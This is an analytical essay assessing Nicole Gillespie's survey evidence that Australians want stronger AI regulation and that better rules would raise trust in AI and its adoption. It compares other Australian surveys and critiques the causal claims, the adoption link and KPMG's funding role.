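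Seven months later, the government announced an AI Safety Institute, a version of one of the campaigners' two policies. This doesn't show that the survey or the scorecard persuaded the government. It rejected the other policy, an AI Act with mandatory guardrails, although Gillespie's figures on regulation supported that policy more directly.

The *Australian AI Policy White Paper* also argues that mistrust is slowing adoption. It reports that 36 per cent of people are willing to trust AI and 78 per cent are worried about negative outcomes, both of which match Gillespie's figures. It also reports that 86 per cent support a new regulatory body, but that figure has a separate reference and may not come from her work.

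The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* makes a similar case about the workplace. The centre, an Australian research group, asks whether the government's approach will undermine trust in AI, and appears to draw on Gillespie's 2025 survey. It criticises the government for holding a new forum on trust, safety and other workplace issues, which it compares to "starting back at square one". It points out that governments and parliamentary committees have held three consultations on AI regulation and two inquiries that covered AI since 2022. It says the government already has plenty of evidence and hasn't acted on it.

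### The government's position in 2026

The government still accepts that trust helps adoption. In 2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, spoke about a new report on public attitudes by the Tech Policy Design Institute, an Australian think tank. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, he told the audience that safety and wide use were "not a trade-off" and that safer AI would increase adoption. This is very close to Gillespie's argument, but he credited the institute's report and did not mention her.

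Charlton then said the government had decided against a central AI authority because AI is part of every industry, so a central authority would duplicate the work of existing regulators. He wants each regulator to treat AI as part of its core job. The AI Safety Institute's role is to identify new risks, decide which agency is responsible for each one and provide technical help. The government will pass a new law when it sees a specific risk that needs one, as he said it had done on privacy and on apps that make fake nude images.

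He also argued that Australians would trust AI more if more of it were Australian. The country has over 1,500 AI start-ups, and he urged local organisations to buy from them so that Australia doesn't become "a renter of foreign intelligence". He offered no evidence in the speech that local ownership increases trust. Local ownership also differs from the safeguards in Gillespie's surveys, since an Australian system can still be inaccurate or unsafe.

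Gillespie's results partly support Charlton's choice of regulators, since most Australians want the government and existing regulators to oversee AI. According to Melbourne Business School, 77 per cent also expect industry to help regulate it. But few think the current safeguards are adequate, so support for existing regulators doesn't mean people are satisfied with those regulators' powers.

Charlton's approach also leaves unsolved a problem the government identified in January 2024, when it said existing laws probably didn't do enough to prevent harm before it occurred. The guardrails would have required companies to test high-risk systems in advance. The AI Safety Institute may spot a danger early and alert the right agency, but the role Charlton described does not include requiring companies to run those tests.

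## Does the survey evidence support her case for regulation?

Gillespie's case for regulation rests on three claims: that the public wants stronger rules, that better rules would make people more willing to trust AI, and that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it. For Australia, there is good evidence that the public wants stronger rules, including from researchers outside her team. The evidence that rules raise trust is a strong correlation, which has several possible explanations. The claim about adoption is the weakest, because use of AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2024 while trust in it fell.

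### Does the public want stronger regulation?

The finding that 70 per cent of people worldwide want AI regulated comes from responses to one statement, that regulation of AI "is needed". Everyone who answered "somewhat agree" or higher counts as wanting regulation. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.

In the United Arab Emirates, a majority agreed that regulation is needed and a majority also agreed that there is already too much, so some people must have held both views.

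Three other groups have put different questions to Australians. In *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported on a University of Queensland survey from early that year, which had 1,141 respondents according to Academic Jobs, a university careers site. Eighty per cent of them considered preventing catastrophic risks from AI as important as preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but they could say so without giving anything up, just as people can when they agree that regulation is needed. A follow-up survey, described in Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), required people to choose between alternatives, as did the Minderoo Foundation's survey of January 2026, published as Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The Tech Policy Design Institute combined a survey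 with focus groups, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in May in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*.

| Source | Australians surveyed | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Just over 1,000 | Whether regulation is needed | 77% agree |
| Noetel | 933 | Whether they fear too little regulation or too much | 74% too little, 26% too much |
| Safe AI Campaign | 2,010 | Whether they prefer strict, balanced or minimal rules | 36% strict, 53% balanced, 5% minimal |
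| Lagonsin | Over 2,300 | Whether they support government oversight | 85% support it |

Noetel's survey also asked about a much larger sacrifice, and 80 per cent of respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This is a real trade-off, but respondents were given both the size of the risk and the benefit of waiting, and had no way to say they thought the risk was far below 5 per cent. The result shows what people would choose if they believed those odds, so it doesn't establish that they are demanding a delay.

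Minderoo's question included a more ordinary drawback, as people who chose strict rules accepted them "even if it slows innovation". Thirty-six per cent chose strict rules straight away. The campaign's headline figure of 69 per cent also counts people who first chose a balanced approach but leaned towards strict rules, however slightly, in a follow-up question. They make up nearly half of the 69 per cent, so the 36 per cent is a better measure of how many Australians would knowingly accept slower innovation. That share had grown from 28 per cent in August 2025, a bigger change than sampling error would normally produce.

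Only 5 per cent wanted minimal rules, so leaving AI to the market has very little public support in Australia. But most people's first choice was a compromise, and they may disagree about what it should contain. Lagonsin reports that 49 per cent preferred rules for particular sectors, alone or alongside a general AI Act.

It's less clear whether understanding AI makes people more or less likely to want regulation. Lagonsin reports that Australians with a general understanding of AI were 39 per cent more likely to support regulation than those with little or none. In Gillespie's 47-country survey, people with AI training were less likely than others to think regulation necessary, as were people on high incomes (54 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent of everyone else). The surveys cover different populations and measure knowledge differently, so both results may be right.

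### Can people give a mandate on laws they don't know?

In politics, a mandate usually means that voters have backed a programme they had a chance to examine. Nine in ten Australians know of no law or policy that applies to AI, so few can have compared the current rules with an alternative.

Some of the evidence suggests that the main gap is in public knowledge of AI laws. Among advanced economies, Gillespie and colleagues found the highest awareness of these laws in Norway, at 32 per cent, followed by Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland, at 24 per cent each. In these five countries, 47 to 52 per cent of people thought the rules were adequate, compared with an average of 37 per cent across advanced economies. People may feel safer when they know which laws protect them, though these countries may also have better protections.

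The Safe AI Campaign found that only 9 per cent of Australians had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. After reading a short description, 57 per cent expected the institute to be effective and 54 per cent said the same of the plan. The descriptions set out what the government hopes to achieve, so they probably encouraged a favourable answer. Even so, only 12 per cent expected the institute to be very effective.

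Publicity can't fill a real gap in the law, though, so Gillespie is sensible to ask for both better rules and better publicity. The mandate she describes is best understood as a demand for safe AI. Australians expect the government to ensure it, but they haven't said whether the government should pass a new act, amend old ones or enforce existing law.

### Would better regulation raise trust?

Gillespie's main evidence on this point is a structural equation model of what predicts trust, which the team fitted to 46,524 responses from all 47 countries. This method estimates each attitude from several survey questions, then calculates how strongly one attitude predicts another when the rest are held constant.

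The model has four drivers of trust, and trust predicts acceptance. Each driver is also directly linked to acceptance. The last column below adds each driver's direct and indirect links to acceptance. The indirect link is the driver's coefficient for trust multiplied by 0.43, the coefficient between trust and acceptance.

| Driver | What it measures | Trust | Acceptance, direct | Acceptance, total |
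|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Belief that rules are adequate, and confidence in organisations | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Motivational | Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | AI literacy and training | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Uncertainty | Concern about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Among people who are alike on the other predictors, someone whose institutional score is one standard deviation higher is predicted to score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust. Together, the predictors account for 79 per cent of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey of attitudes.

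However, the institutional driver includes confidence in organisations as well as adequate rules, so the 0.62 doesn't measure the link with regulation alone. Each part is strongly correlated with trust on its own (0.67 for adequate rules and 0.54 for confidence in organisations), but the published model has no separate coefficient for either.

Some of the questions also overlap. The team measured the adequacy of regulation with four statements, including "There are enough safeguards to make me feel comfortable with the use of AI". Agreeing with this is close to saying that one trusts AI. The model's measure of trust includes perceived trustworthiness, for which people rated whether AI is "safe and secure to use". Part of the strong link between the two measures may come from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

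Even with perfectly distinct questions, a survey taken at one time can't show that one belief causes another. Suppose that 400 people in a sample of 1,000 are generally trusting. Among them, 60 per cent think the rules adequate and 70 per cent trust AI. Among the other 600, the shares are 10 and 13 per cent. Within each group the two answers are unrelated, so the number who give both is simply what chance would produce:

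| Invented group | People | Think rules adequate | Trust AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally trusting | 400 | 240 | 280 | 168 |
| Everyone else | 600 | 60 | 78 | About 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 358 | About 176 |

Of the 300 people who think the rules are adequate, 176 (59 per cent) trust AI, compared with 182 (26 per cent) of the other 700. Neither belief affects the other in this example, so persuading everyone that the rules were adequate wouldn't change how many people trust AI. But a researcher who didn't know about the two groups might conclude that better rules would more than double trust. The totals match those for Australia, where 30 per cent of people think the rules are adequate and 36 per cent trust AI.

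There is evidence that people differ in this way. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites research from England that found a correlation of about 0.45 between people's readiness to trust other people and their readiness to trust automated technology. Gillespie's model doesn't include general trust as a driver, but general trust is unlikely to explain the whole link. The correlation in the invented example is only about 0.3, less than half the one in the survey, although yes-or-no answers tend to give lower correlations than seven-point scales.

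Trust could also influence views of regulation, if people who already like AI see little wrong with the rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, treats trust as a predictor of support for policies to slow AI development or ban some advanced systems. In Gillespie's model, regulation influences trust. Survey data can fit either direction, so choosing between them requires theory or another kind of study.

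Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on method that causality "cannot and should not be inferred" from the data. But in the main text, which policymakers are more likely to read, they still write of "drivers" and of the institutional pathway's "influence" on trust. They also point out that the results resemble those of their 2023 model. This makes the correlation less likely to be a fluke, but a correlation can recur in every survey without being causal.

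Gillespie's case has more direct support from people who say rules would make a difference, as 84 per cent did in her survey. Noetel reports that nine in ten Australians say measures such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Respondents to *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) put national laws among the most important ways to raise trust. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Making AI systems easier to interpret also sounds reassuring, but Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether it increases trust as mixed.

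### What happened when the rules changed?

A new law can raise trust only if people notice it and think better of the rules as a result, which they may not. When Gillespie and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, Australia, Canada and India were all debating AI-specific laws. Yet 73 per cent of Indians thought the existing rules adequate, compared with 30 per cent of Australians and 27 per cent of Canadians. These opinions evidently depend on much more than the state of the law.

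The EU's AI Act is a partial test of Gillespie's argument. It had been in force since August 2024, but she and her colleagues found that people in the countries it covers were no more aware of AI regulation, and no more likely to think it adequate, than people in other advanced economies. Their explanation is that the first obligations under the Act didn't apply until February 2025, just after the survey ended. This is reasonable, so the result is weak evidence against her argument, though it does suggest that passing a law isn't enough to reassure people.

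In the 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the average belief that rules were adequate stayed at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, while willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Views about regulation therefore can't explain the overall fall, which Gillespie and colleagues think probably came from greater experience with the tools.

South Korea is the most interesting case because it had designed a comprehensive AI law and was starting to implement it. Koreans' belief that the rules were adequate rose from 3.4 to 4.0, the largest increase in any of the 17 countries, but their willingness to rely on AI stayed at 4.1. Willingness fell in most other countries, so the law may have prevented a decline. But willingness also held steady in Finland, where belief in the rules fell.

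Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the change in perceived adequacy and the change in willingness to rely on AI is only about 0.3, calculated from the published averages. With so few countries, this could easily be chance. National averages are too crude to rule out an effect, but they support Gillespie's argument much less than the 0.62 in her model does.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could give a random half of a sample an accurate account of the laws that already protect them, then ask everyone how willing they are to rely on AI. Any difference between the two groups would show the effect of publicizing existing laws. To test a change in the law, researchers could survey the same people before and after it takes effect, along with a similar group in a country where the law stayed the same.

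### Do people need to trust AI before they use it?

Gillespie and colleagues describe their four drivers as pathways to "trusted and sustained AI adoption". But the outcome in the model is acceptance, and someone can use a technology without approving of it. In the four countries where AI use at work grew most, people became less willing to rely on AI:

| Country | Employees using AI at work, 2022 | 2024 | Willingness to rely on AI (1 to 7), 2022 | 2024 |
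|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 36% | 59% | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Canada | 34% | 58% | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| UK | 37% | 60% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| US | 37% | 66% | 4.2 | 3.9 |

Other Australian surveys also show widespread use alongside unease. The Safe AI Campaign found that 58 per cent of Australians used AI in January 2026, while 46 per cent thought its risks outweighed its benefits and 33 per cent thought the reverse. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 65 per cent held this view, up eight points since 2023.

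Trust may still matter despite these figures. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted AI more, and some employees use it because they feel they must. In Australia, 41 per cent worry about being left behind if they don't. People may also use a chatbot to draft an email but refuse to let AI make a decision about their health or job. Trust could matter more for such decisions, which a question about regular use hardly measures.

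Regulation may also matter more for people who haven't started using AI. According to Lagonsin, 70 per cent of Australians said they would use AI more under strong rules, and nearly half were open to using it but waiting for safeguards. In Noetel's survey, privacy was the most common barrier to using AI, at 57 per cent, and 32 per cent said they didn't trust the companies that make it. The Safe AI Campaign found that the share of Australians using AI rose by only one percentage point between August 2025 and January 2026. The easiest growth may be over, though six months is too short to be sure. People who say they are waiting for rules may also have other reasons for staying away. Only 27 per cent of Australians aged 60 or over use AI, compared with 77 per cent of those under 30.

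### More trust, or better-placed trust?

Even if better rules raised trust and trust raised adoption, the outcome would be bad if the systems didn't deserve that trust. Everett and colleagues argue that AI being trustworthy is more important than AI being trusted, and that people should trust it only as much as it deserves. They cite studies in which people trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians.

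Everett and colleagues also warn that developers could use certificates and labels for "trustworthy" AI to win trust they haven't earned, much as companies exaggerate their environmental record. This is a problem for Gillespie's assurance mechanisms, which are meant partly to signal that an organisation uses AI responsibly. A certificate that reassures customers without making the system safer would still look successful in a survey that measures only trust.

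Gillespie shares much of this view. She and her colleagues call the lower trust in advanced economies "rational caution", given the state of regulation and people's limited knowledge of AI, and warn against treating it as a deficit. They write that high trust and high use are not ends in themselves, and that high trust can lead to complacency. But they also call low trust a "significant challenge" and recommend ways to increase it. If the caution is rational, it is the systems and the rules that need to improve, whether or not trust rises as a result.

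Her surveys can't show whether people trust AI too little, because they measure only what people think of it. The workplace results suggest that some people trust it too much in practice. According to the Australian results, 57 per cent of employees who use AI have relied on its output without checking its accuracy, though only 36 per cent of Australians say they are willing to trust it.

Regulation can still be justified despite this objection, but for a different reason. Requiring companies to test a medical AI system before selling it is worthwhile if it prevents injuries, even if no patient hears of the rule and trust doesn't change. Noetel also expects adoption to rise because the technology becomes trustworthy, and doubts that education campaigns about its benefits will achieve much.

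### Does KPMG's interest affect the results?

KPMG, which helped to fund the surveys, gains if organisations decide they need advice on governing AI, and its executives have used the results to argue that they do. In Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, KPMG Australia's chief digital officer, John Munnelly, warned that many organisations were adopting AI without proper oversight structures.

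This is no reason to think that anyone altered the answers. Organisations with different interests have also found low trust and strong support for rules. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,511 people for Australia's privacy regulator, only 4 per cent felt they could trust AI companies. One of Gillespie's own results is also awkward for KPMG, because independent third-party checks scored lowest of the assurances, and they are the closest to an auditor's business.

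KPMG's interest is more likely to have affected which questions the team asked and which results the publicity stressed. The surveys cover organisational safeguards in detail but don't ask what people would give up for stricter laws. This focus may simply reflect Gillespie's earlier research, since she studied trust in organisations long before she studied AI. Her team could address part of the doubt by rerunning the model with regulation and confidence in organisations as separate drivers. If confidence in organisations mattered most, the results would support the corporate governance KPMG advises on more than the laws Gillespie wants.
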